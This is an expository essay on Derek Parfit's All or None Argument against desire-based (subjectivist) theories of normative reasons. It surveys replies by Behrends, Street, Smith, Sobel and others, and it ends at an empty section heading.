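# Parfit's All or None Argument against Desire-Based Theories of Reasons

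## What does the All or None Argument say, and which theories does it attack?

Derek Parfit (1942–2017), a British moral philosopher, published the All or None Argument in the first volume of *On What Matters* (2011) to oppose the view that our reasons for acting come from our desires. Parfit argues that if this view were true, someone who wanted to be in agony for its own sake could have a reason to seek agony that was strong enough to settle what that person ought to do. He thinks nobody could have such a reason. He concludes that no desire gives anyone a reason, including ordinary desires such as wanting to dance or to see a friend.

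### Reasons and where they come from

In this debate, "reason" means a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of an action, or of an attitude such as a belief or a desire. For example, the fact that calling an ambulance would save a life is a reason to call one. Philosophers call what actually moves a person to act a motivating reason. Parfit's *Rationality and Reasons* (2001) separates the two with the case of a hotel guest who falsely believes that the hotel is on fire. The belief explains why the guest jumps into the canal, and may even make jumping rational, but the guest has no normative reason to jump because there is no fire. If the canal is frozen, the guest has a normative reason not to jump, even if they haven't noticed the ice.

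The dispute is over what makes a fact a normative reason. Behrends (2016), in *Normative Source and Extensional Adequacy*, borrows a case from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. Ronnie and Bradley are both invited to a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley hates it. It seems plain that Ronnie has a reason to go that Bradley lacks, and the obvious explanation is that Ronnie wants something Bradley doesn't.

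Subjectivists extend that explanation to all our reasons for acting. They hold that these reasons all depend on our present desires, or on the desires we would have after some process of deliberation. Parfit used to call such views "desire-based theories", and Behrends calls the view "source internalism". Objectivists hold that our reasons for acting come from facts that make some aims worth achieving, not from our desiring those aims.

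An objectivist can agree that Ronnie has a reason to go to the party. Parfit points out that having a desire often makes other things true, such as that fulfilling it would be pleasant or that leaving it unfulfilled would be distressing or distracting. These further facts can be reasons. Ronnie's reason to go is the enjoyment the party would bring, not the desire to dance, even though there would be no enjoyment without the love of dancing. Parfit can therefore deny that desires give us reasons while accepting that what we have reason to do often varies with what we want.

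Parfit also uses this overlap to explain how so many people, including the many economists who define rationality in terms of desire, could have accepted a false theory. Most of the time people want things that are worth having, so the two theories recommend the same acts. The theories differ on what makes a reason strong, which for most subjectivists is the strength of the desire and for objectivists is how worthwhile the aim is. They differ more deeply on whether we can have reasons for our most basic desires. These differences are hard to see in ordinary cases. They are clearer when a person strongly wants something worthless, or worse than worthless, and the All or None Argument uses examples of such people.

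### Which desires are supposed to count

According to the simplest subjectivist theory, every present desire gives a reason. Few subjectivists want to defend this theory, and Parfit does not target it.

One difficulty is that many desires are only for means. Someone may want medical treatment in order to recover, so that they can finish a great work of art and win posthumous fame. If they stop caring about fame, and don't want to recover or finish the work for its own sake, there is no longer any point in wanting the treatment. So it is natural to trace the reasons back to the desire at the end of the chain. Parfit calls this a telic desire, meaning a desire for something as an end, or for its own sake.

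Telic desires can rest on mistakes too. A person might long to live in some city, for no further purpose, while picturing a city that has long since changed beyond recognition. It would be odd to say that this longing gives the person a reason to move there. Subjectivists therefore tend to appeal to the desires that would survive, or emerge from, ideal deliberation, in which a person knows all the relevant facts and follows the rules of procedural rationality. These are rules for deliberating well: imagine fully the important effects of each possible act, assess probabilities correctly, avoid wishful thinking. Parfit concludes that the best candidates for reason-giving desires are the telic desires we would have after deliberating in this way, and he runs the All or None Argument against that version of the theory. (He also doubts that subjectivists can explain why they ask for informed desires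 at all, a separate objection that he calls the Incoherence Argument.)

On Parfit's view, subjectivists must appeal only to *procedural* rationality. If they say that we have most reason to do whatever we would choose if we were fully informed and rational, and add that any fully rational person would want to avoid agony, objectivists can say exactly the same thing. Parfit thinks "rational" is ambiguous here, as the passages quoted in Smith's *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics* show. Procedural rationality concerns how we choose, while substantive rationality concerns what we choose and requires wanting what there is reason to want, such as the avoidance of one's own agony.

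If a subjectivist builds this second kind of rationality into ideal deliberation, the ideal deliberator wants to avoid agony because there is already a reason to, which lies in what agony is like. The desire responds to this reason and so cannot be its source, which makes the view objectivist. In *Introduction*, a summary of an earlier draft of Parfit's book, Suikkanen (2009) points out that simply stipulating that a fully rational person must want to avoid future agony assumes the reasons the theory was meant to explain. Suikkanen adds that the two camps could agree about every reason and still disagree, since objectivists explain rationality in terms of reasons and subjectivists do the reverse.

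Parfit thinks someone can deliberate flawlessly and end up with almost any desire. The possible exceptions are a few desires that a person may need in order to be an agent at all, which procedural rationality might require. Smith objects that a subjectivist might derive an aversion to agony from procedural rules instead of assuming it, which would concede nothing to the objectivist. Unless some such derivation works, subjectivists have to allow that very strange telic desires could survive ideal deliberation.

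### The five steps

Parfit states the argument in a few sentences on page 90. The numbering below is Behrends's. In paraphrase:

1. If desires give us reasons for acting, then all that matters is whether an act would fulfil the telic desires we now have, once we have deliberated ideally. What these desires are *for* makes no difference.
2. So either all desires of this kind give us reasons, or none of them do.
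3. If they all did, we could have decisive reasons to bring agony on ourselves as an end, to waste our lives, or to pursue any number of other bad or worthless aims.
4. We could not have decisive reasons to do these things.
5. So no desire of this kind gives us any reason, either to act or to want anything.

A decisive reason is a reason, or set of reasons, that outweighs all the reasons on the other side.

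The argument depends heavily on its first step, the claim that the content of a desire makes no difference. Behrends, who is not a subjectivist, thinks all subjectivists should accept this claim. In the party case, they explain Ronnie's reason by the fact that he *wants* to dance, not by anything special about dancing. A love of chess would equally explain a reason to go to a chess club. A subjectivist who disqualified certain desires because of their objects would be judging which aims are worth having, as objectivists do. Chappell (2021) points out in *Parfit's Ethics* that if someone wants to count blades of grass exactly as much as they want to avoid agony, the two desires have the same standing for a subjectivist.

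The second step needs a small change. A prisoner who cannot leave the cell may want, as an end, to visit Seattle. Subjectivists need not say that this desire gives the prisoner a reason to do anything, because the prisoner can do nothing to fulfil it. So it is not quite true that all such desires give reasons if any do. Behrends instead claims that either all of these desires *could* give us reasons or none of them could. This change does not help subjectivists, since people who want to be in agony can usually act on that desire.

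With that repair and a matching one in step 3, the rest follows logically. Either all of the desires in question give us reasons or none do. If all of them did, something impossible would follow, so none do. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the premises (steps 1, 3 and 4) or the move from step 1 to step 2. Sharon Street, the best-known critic of Parfit's examples, rejects step 4 and accepts that a sufficiently strange person would have correspondingly strange reasons.

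### The person who wants agony

Parfit's main example for steps 3 and 4 is Case Two (page 83), in which someone wants to have a period of agony at some time in the future. Parfit rules out the explanations that would make this desire intelligible. The person is neither a masochist who wants the pain as a means to sexual pleasure nor a repentant sinner who wants it as deserved punishment, and the agony would serve no other desire or aim of theirs. They want it as an end, and after ideal deliberation they decide to bring it about if they can.

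Parfit adds that neither the agony nor wanting it would frustrate any of the person's other present desires. He needs this detail to show that the person has a decisive reason, rather than just some reason, to seek the agony. Most people who took up a self-destructive aim would also want to keep their health or spare their families, and a subjectivist could say that these desires give stronger reasons against the aim. In Case Two there are no such desires, so if reasons come only from what the person now wants, all of the person's reasons favour the agony. Behrends tightens the case further by adding that the person chooses the agony over every other act open to them.

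Parfit's account of pain is meant to answer the objection that nobody can want *agony*, because a sensation that someone welcomes is no longer agony. On his view, the conscious state of having a sensation that one dislikes is bad, but the sensation in itself is not. He distinguishes this kind of dislike, which he calls hedonic, from a meta-hedonic desire, which is a desire to be in such a state or not to be in it. The person in Case Two will hate the sensation when it comes, as intensely as anyone would, but now wants to be in that state of hating it.

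Parfit answers the objection that such a desire is inconceivable by saying that we can want what we know will be bad for us. This reply is a little quick, because people who knowingly want what is bad for them usually see something appealing in it, and Parfit's example rules that out. Still, the argument requires only that such a person could exist, even if none ever has, and that subjectivists have no rule that would keep the desire from providing reasons.

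### The Agony Argument, and a stronger conclusion

Case Two is easy to confuse with an example that Parfit uses for a different purpose in his Agony Argument. There he imagines someone who knows that a period of agony lies ahead and does not want it, but has no desire to avoid it either. After ideal deliberation this person still does not care, and avoiding the agony would not serve anything else they want. Subjectivists must then say that the person has no reason to avoid it. Parfit concludes that subjectivism is false, because everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony and to try to avoid it.

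The natural reply is that the person will certainly want the agony to stop once it begins. Parfit answers that subjectivists can appeal only to the desires a person has now, or would have now after deliberating. He thinks they also can't appeal to the person's dislike of the sensation, because hedonic dislike is not a desire and nobody can dislike, in this sense, a sensation they are not yet having. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, rejects this defence and argues that subjectivists can account for our reasons to avoid future agony. Sobel grants, however, that Parfit has chosen a strong case. Critics used to complain that subjectivism gives people with no moral concerns no reason to be moral, and many subjectivists were willing to accept that, but the claim that some people have no reason to avoid agony is much harder to accept.

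In the Agony Argument, Parfit objects that subjectivists recognise too few reasons, because they cannot account for the reason to avoid the agony. In the All or None Argument, he objects that they recognise too many. An answer to one objection need not answer the other. A subjectivist who manages to account for the missing reason is still left with the unwanted one, although the new reason might outweigh it.

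The All or None Argument also has a stronger conclusion than the Agony Argument. Subjectivists say that *all* our reasons depend on our desires, so a single reason that does not is enough to refute them. The Agony Argument, if it works, supplies one. But it leaves open whether Ronnie's reason comes from his desire, so it is compatible with hybrid theories, on which some reasons come from desires and others do not. Step 5 of the All or None Argument rules out these theories too, which is why Behrends calls its conclusion logically stronger than the denial of subjectivism. Parfit had held this stronger view for years, having already written in *Rationality and Reasons* that, on the theory he accepted, "no reasons are provided by desires".

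Such a sweeping conclusion is also easier to refute, because it is false if even one desire gives someone a reason. Sobel, who works from a draft of November 2009 and calls the argument the "All or Nothing Argument", identifies a possible counterexample. Parfit believes that our hedonic likings and dislikings give us reasons. If they were a kind of desire, then some desires would give us reasons, and step 5 would be false on Parfit's own view. In conversation with Sobel, Parfit was inclined to put less weight on the difference between likings and desires when defending the Agony Argument, but the All or None Argument depends on that difference.

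## Can idealizing our desires keep the absurd ones from giving reasons?

Subjectivists already set aside desires that rest on ignorance or confusion, so they may hope to set aside the desire for agony in the same way. If the test excluded that desire but kept Ronnie's love of dancing, the All or None Argument would fail. But the test can't depend on whether agony is worth wanting, because that would make it an objectivist test.

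Information usually changes what we want by showing us that we were wrong about what we would get. In an example from Bernard Williams, someone wants to drink what is in a glass, thinking it is gin when it is petrol. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) adds a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who has no wish for pineapple but would love it on tasting it. The person in Case Two, who wants a period of agony as an end, already knows what the sensation will feel like and that they will hate it. Learning more facts or getting a good night's sleep might still make the desire fade, but neither would show that the desire was a mistake.

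The procedural rules don't help either, because this person already follows them and has no conflicting aims to reconcile. As Behrends points out, a successful filter would have to make it *impossible* for a desire with this object to qualify, not just make such desires rare among people who had reflected well.

### Desires that nobody can act on

Hopeless desires do fail to give reasons, as Behrends's example of the prisoner who wants to visit Seattle showed. Mark Schroeder, who devised the case of Ronnie and Bradley, has a theory that explains why. He holds that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps to explain why doing it would promote the object of one of their desires. The price of a flight might be such a fact for a free person who wanted to see Seattle. There are no such facts for the prisoner, because nothing the prisoner can do would help bring about a visit.

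Behrends also mentions a desire to draw a four-sided triangle, which is harder to fit into the repaired step 2, the claim that either all ideally considered telic desires *could* give us reasons or none could. Nobody could ever promote that aim, so if "could" means "would in some possible situation", this desire could not give a reason, while others could. The claim has to mean that all of these desires are of the right kind to give reasons, whether or not anyone can promote their aims.

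On that reading, the exception is harmless to subjectivism. The triangle desire gives no reason because no act would promote its object, and a subjectivist can recognize that without judging whether four-sided triangles would be worth having. To exclude the achievable desire in Case Two as well, a subjectivist would need a further formal rule, one that makes no reference to what the desires are for.

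### Conflict with a person's values

Donald Hubin, another defender of subjectivism, proposes that a desire gives someone a reason only if it does not conflict with that person's values, and this condition does look formal. He has in mind the alienation that can arise between people's desires and their deepest commitments. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette but wish to be rid of the craving, which may then not seem to express the smoker's own point of view.

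Behrends replies that Hubin's condition does not affect Case Two, because none of the person's values conflicts with being in agony. The condition rules out only desires that the person disowns, and the person in this case has no such desires.

A subjectivist might make the stronger demand that a person's values positively *support* each desire that counts. That would threaten many harmless desires. Ronnie, for example, may simply love dancing, without holding any further value that dancing serves. The person in Case Two, meanwhile, might value being in agony, in whatever sense of valuing the subjectivist has in mind. To rule that out, the subjectivist would have to say which things a person can value without error, which would again ban certain contents.

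### What full rationality might require

Michael Smith makes a more ambitious proposal. He tries to show that a fully rational person would have to want certain things, without banning any content at the start. On his analysis of desirability, to believe that something is desirable is, very roughly, to believe that we would desire it if we were fully informed and rational. Our actual desires are correct when they match the desires we would then have. For the analysis to be subjectivist, Smith must explain full rationality without relying on claims about what there is reason to want.

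Smith starts from a rational agent's capacities to believe things for reasons and to realize desires. These can interfere with each other, as when someone who badly wants to be healthy comes to believe that they are, despite the evidence. Smith takes full rationality to involve a maximally coherent psychology, and suggests that the two capacities cohere only in someone who has a dominant desire not to interfere with anyone's exercise of them, now or in the future, and another to do what they can to ensure that they and other people have these capacities. Smith adds that agony is guaranteed to undermine the exercise of the capacities, which may be what distinguishes it from mere pain. So every fully rational person would want to avoid agony, as a means to keeping their powers of thought and action.

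Smith offers this as a reply to the Agony Argument, but it would also damage the All or None Argument. A fully rational person might still have some desire for agony for its own sake. But because the desires Smith derives are dominant, this desire could not provide a *decisive* reason, so step 3 would be false.

If the derivation works, it also undermines Parfit's distinction between procedural and substantive rationality. Parfit allows subjectivists only the procedural kind, and Smith replies that this confuses a theory's basic claims with the claims that follow from them. A theory can start from purely structural claims about coherence and end by requiring everyone to want to avoid agony. The only remaining difference would be the order of explanation, since Parfit explains rationality in terms of reasons and Smith explains reasons in terms of rationality.

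It is unclear whether the derivation works, because Smith leaves large gaps in it and admits that he does not give all of the arguments. The danger of wishful thinking may show that a coherent person must want to keep their wishes from corrupting their beliefs. It is much less clear why coherence should also require concern for everybody else's capacities, or why these desires must dominate all others. The person in Case Two could be scrupulous about evidence and still want to be in agony.

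The step about agony is doubtful too. Someone might want to have a sensation they intensely dislike for an hour if it left them able to think, or might accept a brief loss of their powers, as patients do when they accept an anaesthetic. Smith can insist that a state which leaves our powers intact is not agony, but then Parfit can change the example to intense pain. Even where the derivation succeeds, it oddly implies that agony is something to avoid because it stops us from thinking and acting, rather than because of how it feels.

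Others have tried to derive substantial requirements from consistency. Julia Markovits argues in *Moral Reason* that immoral action is necessarily incoherent or inconsistent. In *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, Sobel (2016) calls her case for this conclusion exceptionally clear but tries to resist it. Such an argument attracts subjectivists because, if it succeeded, it would give them reasons that hold for everyone without relying on values that are independent of desire. But the more an argument derives from coherence, the more its critics will suspect that it depends on a substantive assumption.

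### Desires that support the opposite reason

Instead of removing the desire for agony, a subjectivist might look for another desire that gives the person a reason to avoid agony. Schroeder's theory makes such reasons easy to find, because an act promotes the object of a desire if it makes that object even slightly more likely than it would be if the person did nothing. A single act can therefore promote the objects of a great many desires. Schroeder thus suggests that some reasons are "massively overdetermined", meaning that everyone has them, whatever they want, because virtually any desire would explain them.

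This idea has some force for actual people, since nearly all of us have projects that agony would disrupt, and so have desires that support avoiding it. But Parfit stipulates that the person in Case Two has no desire that the agony would frustrate. Behrends doubts that weakening the idea of promotion any further would help, because avoiding the agony doesn't promote a desire to be in it.

A defender of Schroeder could object that Parfit is not entitled to the stipulation if virtually any desire supports avoiding agony. But a person's only telic desire could be to be in agony next week. This desire would support many ordinary acts, such as eating and staying out of the road until then, but it would not support avoiding the agony. Behrends adds that a theory of reasons, if true, is presumably necessarily true, so it has to hold for all possible agents, including this one, even if nobody like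 this exists.

Schroeder later showed some sympathy for a way of closing this gap that comes from David Velleman's work. Perhaps a being must have some particular desire to be an agent at all. If the being in Case Two lacked that desire, it would have no reasons of any kind, and Parfit's example would no longer show that an agent could have a decisive reason to seek agony.

Behrends grants that there may be such a desire, but doubts that it could do what subjectivists need. It must be very general, because anyone who acts must have it. A desire to collect baseball cards could not qualify, since people can act without wanting to collect them. Velleman has suggested, at different times, a desire for autonomy and a desire for self-understanding, and Kieran Setiya defends a similar view about self-knowledge. The person in Case Two has decided, after flawless deliberation, to bring agony on themselves.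 If they also had any of these desires, then by doing something else they would be acting against their own considered decision and would make less sense to themselves. The added desire therefore seems to give them a further reason to seek the agony.

A desire specific enough to rule out agony, such as a concern for one's own future comfort, does not seem necessary for action. People who neglect their future comfort seem to act all the time.

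### Why should informed desires count at all?

Parfit's Incoherence Argument challenges the subjectivist's right to idealize our desires in the first place. Objectivists can easily explain why we should inform ourselves before deciding what to aim at. The facts about our possible aims may give us reasons to want some of them and not others, and we can't respond to those reasons if we don't know the facts. Subjectivists deny that facts about an aim can give us reasons to want it as an end, so Parfit thinks they have no good explanation of why it matters whether our telic desires are informed.

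The argument is aimed at some Kantians as well as followers of Hume, who held that reason alone cannot tell us what to want. The blog post *Parfit's "Incoherence Argument"* (2011) notes that Parfit cites Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian who gives a central place to our reflective endorsement of our desires and aims. Parfit asks what, on such views, our reflection responds to if we have no reasons to want one thing rather than another until we have endorsed it.

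David Enoch had raised a closely related question in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel's 2009 paper summarizes and answers. Enoch compares idealization to checking the batteries in a watch. We check them because the time does not depend on what the watch reads, and a watch in good order is more likely to read correctly. If the time were whatever the watch read, checking would be pointless. Similarly, improving our desires makes sense if they track what is valuable independently of them. But subjectivists hold that desires of the right sort make things valuable, so they cannot use this explanation.

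Enoch also denies that idealized theories can justify idealizing desires by giving more plausible verdicts, since a theorist can adjust almost any theory to give the right verdicts. Subjectivists might reply that we ordinarily trust informed desires more than uninformed ones. Enoch answers that we do so because we think, perhaps wrongly, that informed desires are better guides to independent values. He concedes only that a theorist who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value is in a better position.

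Sobel answers that a misinformed desire is for a thing as the person falsely imagines it, and so is not fully a desire for the actual thing. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she pictures, which is not available to her. Information matters because it makes our desires respond to their objects as they really are. The ideal deliberator does have independent facts to get right, but these are about what each option would be like, not how good it would be.

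Sobel illustrates this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might cleanse the person's palate between samples, keep their hunger constant and vary the order of the flavours. These precautions have a clear purpose even though the tester has no prior view about which flavour the person should prefer and might not know which flavour is which.

Enoch also thinks that subjectivists should start from *actual* desires, because they want a person's good or reasons to connect with the person as they are. Sobel is unconvinced, because when we visit a town, we ask local people where to eat, and we don't regard the preferences we would form with their knowledge as alien to us. Sobel makes this case about well-being but thinks it extends to reasons for acting, and later says that it also answers Parfit's version of the worry.

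The dispute is not settled. Enoch wrote a further reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders have both overlooked how much the roles of idealization can differ. Dorsey thinks that subjectivism calls for idealization, but not in the way that most subjectivists suppose. Still, Sobel seems to have found what Enoch asked for, a reason to prefer informed desires that does not presuppose independent values.

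But this reason for idealizing does not exclude the desire for agony. The person in Case Two wants agony with an accurate understanding of what it will be like, so the desire fully meets Sobel's standard. The ice cream test is fair because the tester does not care which flavour wins, and a subjectivist who defends idealization in this way has to be equally neutral about agony.

### The dilemma for idealized values

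Idealized-values accounts face the same problem. On these accounts, what is valuable for someone, or what they have reason to do, depends on what they would want after ideal reflection. Sobel lists Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among those who developed or endorsed such accounts of a person's good. Anyone who holds such a view must decide how much the ideal should include.

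If the ideal is purely procedural, requiring only things like full information, vivid imagination and consistency, a person could meet it and still want to be in agony, or want other people to be. If the ideal person must also be humane, or must care about their own future suffering, the account will give better verdicts, but only because its author has already decided that suffering is bad and chosen the ideal person accordingly. The account was meant to explain value by what the ideal person wants, but now the badness of suffering explains what that person wants.

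Procedural and substantive ideals are easy to confuse. Requiring someone to imagine another person's pain vividly is procedural, since it concerns how well they grasp the facts, but requiring them to be moved by what they imagine is substantive, since they could grasp the pain perfectly and still be indifferent to it or, like the person in Case Two, want it.

Arthur Ripstein, another critic whom Sobel discusses, thinks that we can choose between possible idealizations only by looking at their results, and that judging the results requires an independent standard of practical reason. Sobel's ice cream test is a good reply where the choice is between a more and a less accurate picture of the options. It helps less when a person's informed desires conflict. Someone may see clearly what a life of adventure and a life of quiet study would each be like and want both, and a more accurate picture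 need not settle which desire should take priority.

It is also doubtful that anyone could be perfectly informed. Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could accurately experience all their possible first kisses, because after the first few they could no longer experience one as a person who had never been kissed. If a subjectivist used this to argue that a perfectly informed person who wants agony is impossible, the same argument would rule out a perfectly informed person who wants to dance, and Ronnie would lose his reason too.

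Letting each person's own standards settle which kind of reflection is ideal for them may not exclude the desire in Case Two, because that person might well approve of the deliberation that left it intact. If the subjectivist appeals instead to the standards that the person would hold after *ideal* reflection, the account is circular, because we would have to know which reflection is ideal before we could identify those standards.

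The dilemma does not affect people who use reflection only as evidence of what is valuable. An objectivist can ask what they would want if they were calmer and better informed, and treat the answer as reliable but fallible evidence. If the answer were "agony", they could conclude that the reflection had gone wrong. Someone who thinks that ideal reflection makes things valuable cannot draw this conclusion. They can say that almost everyone who reflected well would want to avoid agony, which is very likely true and makes reflection a fairly safe guide in practice. But their account still implies that if someone reflected ideally and wanted agony above all else, that person would have most reason to seek agony.

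## Can a subjectivist accept or outweigh the reasons that strange desires would give?

If no filter removes the desire for agony, subjectivists can still resist Parfit's conclusion in two ways. They can deny step 4 and accept that someone with this desire would have a decisive reason to seek agony. Or they can deny step 3 by finding another attitude that would always give the person a stronger reason not to.

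### Ideally coherent eccentrics

The philosopher Sharon Street makes the best-known case for accepting such reasons in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On her view, which she calls Humean constructivism, what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values, given the non-normative facts. She thinks neither reason nor the nature of valuing settles what those values must be, so people who start with very different values can have very different reasons.

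The paper came out two years before *On What Matters*, so it is not a reply to the published All or None Argument. Behrends applies the paper to that argument and quotes its central passage at length.

Street's imagined agents, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, have bizarre aims but no false factual beliefs or inconsistencies. When a philosopher describes such a person in a line or two, we easily picture an ordinary human being with one mad wish added, who would probably be ill, confused or in conflict with themselves. Street asks us to imagine the eccentric in full detail. She expects us then either to stop having clear intuitions about the case or to come to agree with the subjectivist.

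One of these agents is an ideally coherent anorexic, who would rather starve to death than lose a trim figure. Street imagines that long talks with this woman convince us that she is perfectly consistent and has no illusions about the facts, and that we might then say "Go for it". Street compares her to a mountaineer who knowingly accepts an enormous risk of dying for a chance to summit K2. Street thinks the two cases are not fundamentally different, though we may find the woman's taste harder to relate to than the climber's ambition.

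It is harder to wish Street's ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, well. If he values torturing people for fun, and nothing else he values counts against it, Street's view seems to imply that he has most reason to torture them. Angra Mainyu, a commenter on exapologist's blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), reports that Street advises us to set aside our intuitions about *moral* reasons in this case, because these may not be the same as a person's overall normative reasons. We could then call Caligula's acts monstrous, and do all we can to stop him, without claiming that he has a reason to stop.

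The same reader raises the difficulty that Caligula would seem morally bad whatever anyone valued, which suggests that moral truths don't depend on our attitudes even if truths about reasons do. In any case, separating the two kinds of reason does little to answer the examples that matter most to Parfit's argument. The person in Case Two wrongs nobody by seeking agony, so the intuition there is about what this person has reason to do, and there is no moral intuition to set aside.

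### Beatrice and the climber

Behrends bases a case called Starvation on Street's anorexic and an earlier version by Allan Gibbard. Beatrice prefers a slim physique to any physique large enough to keep her alive. She wants it as an end, and the preference survives ideal deliberation. Starving would frustrate none of her other desires, and she has options that would not kill her. Behrends stresses that Beatrice is very unlike people who actually suffer from anorexia nervosa. Behrends and Street agree that subjectivism gives Beatrice most reason to starve herself. Street thinks this verdict is right, but Behrends thinks it is a reason to reject the theory.

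Behrends first questions whether the imagined conversation supports Street's verdict, since we often give up trying to talk someone out of a plan without conceding that they have most reason, or any reason, to carry it out. A referee objected that Street's speaker does more than give up, because telling Beatrice that she *should* do whatever floats her boat sounds like a judgement about her reasons. Behrends replies that it might be reasonable to say this to Beatrice without believing it. This seems right, but it shows only that the conversation is weak evidence for Street's verdict, not that the verdict is wrong.

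Behrends then argues that the comparison with the climber is unhelpful because the climber accepts a high risk of death, whereas Beatrice can get the figure she wants only by dying. Street partly anticipates this objection by imagining a climber on the summit who knows that a gathering storm will kill him on the way down. But that climber may have learned of the storm only after setting out. His joy at the top shows that a doomed person can be thrilled, not that it made sense to choose certain death.

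Climbing K2 is also an achievement that takes skill and long training, and Behrends thinks we are right to value such achievements. Starving presumably takes no comparable skill. Street would not accept that achievements have value independently of what anyone cares about, but if we approve of the climb because we admire the achievement, our approval does not extend to Beatrice.

Street imagines the anorexic delighted by her brief moments of beauty, and objectivists can count delight as a reason, just as they count Ronnie's enjoyment of dancing. Some of our sympathy for the anorexic may therefore come from her pleasure. To test subjectivism, we should imagine a Beatrice who gets no pleasure from her figure and simply wants to have it, and it is much harder to say "Go for it" to her.

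Behrends ends up doubting the verdict on the climber too. Perhaps both the climber and Beatrice have most reason to cultivate new interests that won't kill them. If only present desires count, neither has any reason to do this, however easy it would be, and Behrends also finds that implausible.

Behrends concedes that step 4 is false as Parfit words it. Suppose that Beatrice must die either by starving or in some other way that is equally bad for her. Her preference for one of these then seems to give her decisive reason to pursue it, even though it is a terrible end. Behrends therefore limits steps 3 and 4 to cases in which the person could avoid such outcomes. The original Beatrice could avoid starving, because she would live if she chose to. Her psychology makes that choice unlikely, but Behrends sees no reason to think she is like an addict who would reach for a cigarette whatever she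 chose.

### Does step 4 beg the question?

A subjectivist may feel that step 4 simply denies what the theory implies, and so cannot fairly serve as a premise against it. Behrends answers that a judgement about a case is not a theory. People can be confident that Beatrice should not starve herself without having any view about what makes a fact a reason. Subjectivists also test theories against cases, since many of them exclude misinformed desires in order to avoid implausible verdicts. Behrends thinks they can't object to the method when it gives a result they dislike. (This second point has less force against Sobel, whose defence of the exclusion does not rest on verdicts about cases.)

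Behrends is right that step 4 does not assume objectivism. A better objection for subjectivists is that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about people so unlike us. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes Street's explanation of the corresponding intuition that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony. Nearly all of us have desires that give us such a reason, including general ones such as a desire for future pleasure. We find it hard to imagine anyone without them, so we generalize too far from our own experience. On this account the intuition should fade when we imagine the eccentric properly, but for Behrends, and presumably for many others, it does not.

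Street has another way to cast doubt on the intuition. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argues against evaluative truths that are independent of all our attitudes, because natural selection has shaped our evaluative judgements. Animals that avoid agony and starvation tend to leave more offspring, so we would probably find step 4 compelling whether or not it was true.

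Parfit replied that evolution could well have led us to true beliefs about such matters. Street answers him in an essay for *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2017), a collection on Parfit edited by Peter Singer. According to Sepielli's review of the collection, Street objects that Parfit's argument that evolution made us reliable assumes the very beliefs in question. In the same volume, Richard Chappell advises objectivists to reject Street's demand for a defence that doesn't rely on those beliefs. Sepielli is less sure that they can. Street's own view meets the demand, and we seem able to meet it for our perception of ordinary objects, so it is not obvious why ethics should be exempt.

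So although step 4 does not beg the question against subjectivism, Parfit's defence of our confidence in that step may be circular. But Street's evolutionary argument, if it works, only weakens our evidence that Beatrice should not starve herself, and gives us no evidence that she should.

Street also points out that, on her view, people can be mistaken about what they ought to do if they reason badly from their own values or have the facts wrong. This answers the crude complaint that subjectivism makes everyone infallible about their reasons, but it doesn't help with Beatrice, whose reasoning and information are flawless.

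A review of *On What Matters, Volume III* describes Parfit as deeply unsettled by the opposition of Street, Bernard Williams and others. In that volume he tried to interpret many of his opponents as seeking the same normative truths he was. Step 4 is a less secure starting point if thoughtful people can consider the examples carefully and still reject it.

### Future Tuesday Indifference

Street's title refers to an older example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that when Tuesday comes, he will care about the pain as anyone would and regret his choice. He has no false beliefs, but Parfit thinks his preference is plainly irrational.

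Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes Street's two interpretations of the man. On one, his preferences change at midnight. From Wednesday to Monday he plots to put his suffering on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot. It is then almost as if a different person took over his body every Tuesday, and we may be uneasy partly because the man tries to push his suffering onto that person.

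On Street's other reading, the man is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. Perhaps through some odd evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might remain calm on hot coals. Chappell calls this man Indy. Since Indy doesn't suffer on Tuesdays, he is sensible to schedule his operations then.

Chappell objects that Indy does not have the preference we were asked to consider. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. So he may be responding to a difference in what the pain is like rather than to the date.

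To test whether the date itself matters to Indy, Chappell offers him a choice between two experiences of the same kind. A machine will give him either the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and is not an eccentric. If he chooses Tuesday, he accepts much worse suffering because of the date, and seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

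Street could consistently say that a man who chose Tuesday had most reason to do so, as she says of the anorexic. But filling in the details would then no longer make her verdict more attractive. The detached reading can't make Case Two easier to accept either, because Parfit stipulates that the person will intensely dislike the sensation when it comes.

A subjectivist can also agree with Parfit that the man is irrational. Michael Smith argues that Future Tuesday Indifference draws an arbitrary distinction and so makes a person's desires less coherent. Parfit replies, in a passage that Sobel quotes, that a preference is arbitrary only if nothing about its object gives us a reason for it. To explain why a preference based on the day of an ordeal is arbitrary when one based on its painfulness isn't, we must say that painfulness gives us a reason and the day of the week doesn't. Parfit thinks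 only objectivists can say this.

Even if Smith is right, coherence rules out only certain combinations of desires. Chappell points out in *Parfit's Ethics* that the man could remove the arbitrary distinction by becoming indifferent to future agony on every day, which would make things worse. Someone who wanted agony equally on all seven days would be just as consistent.

### The dislike that comes with agony

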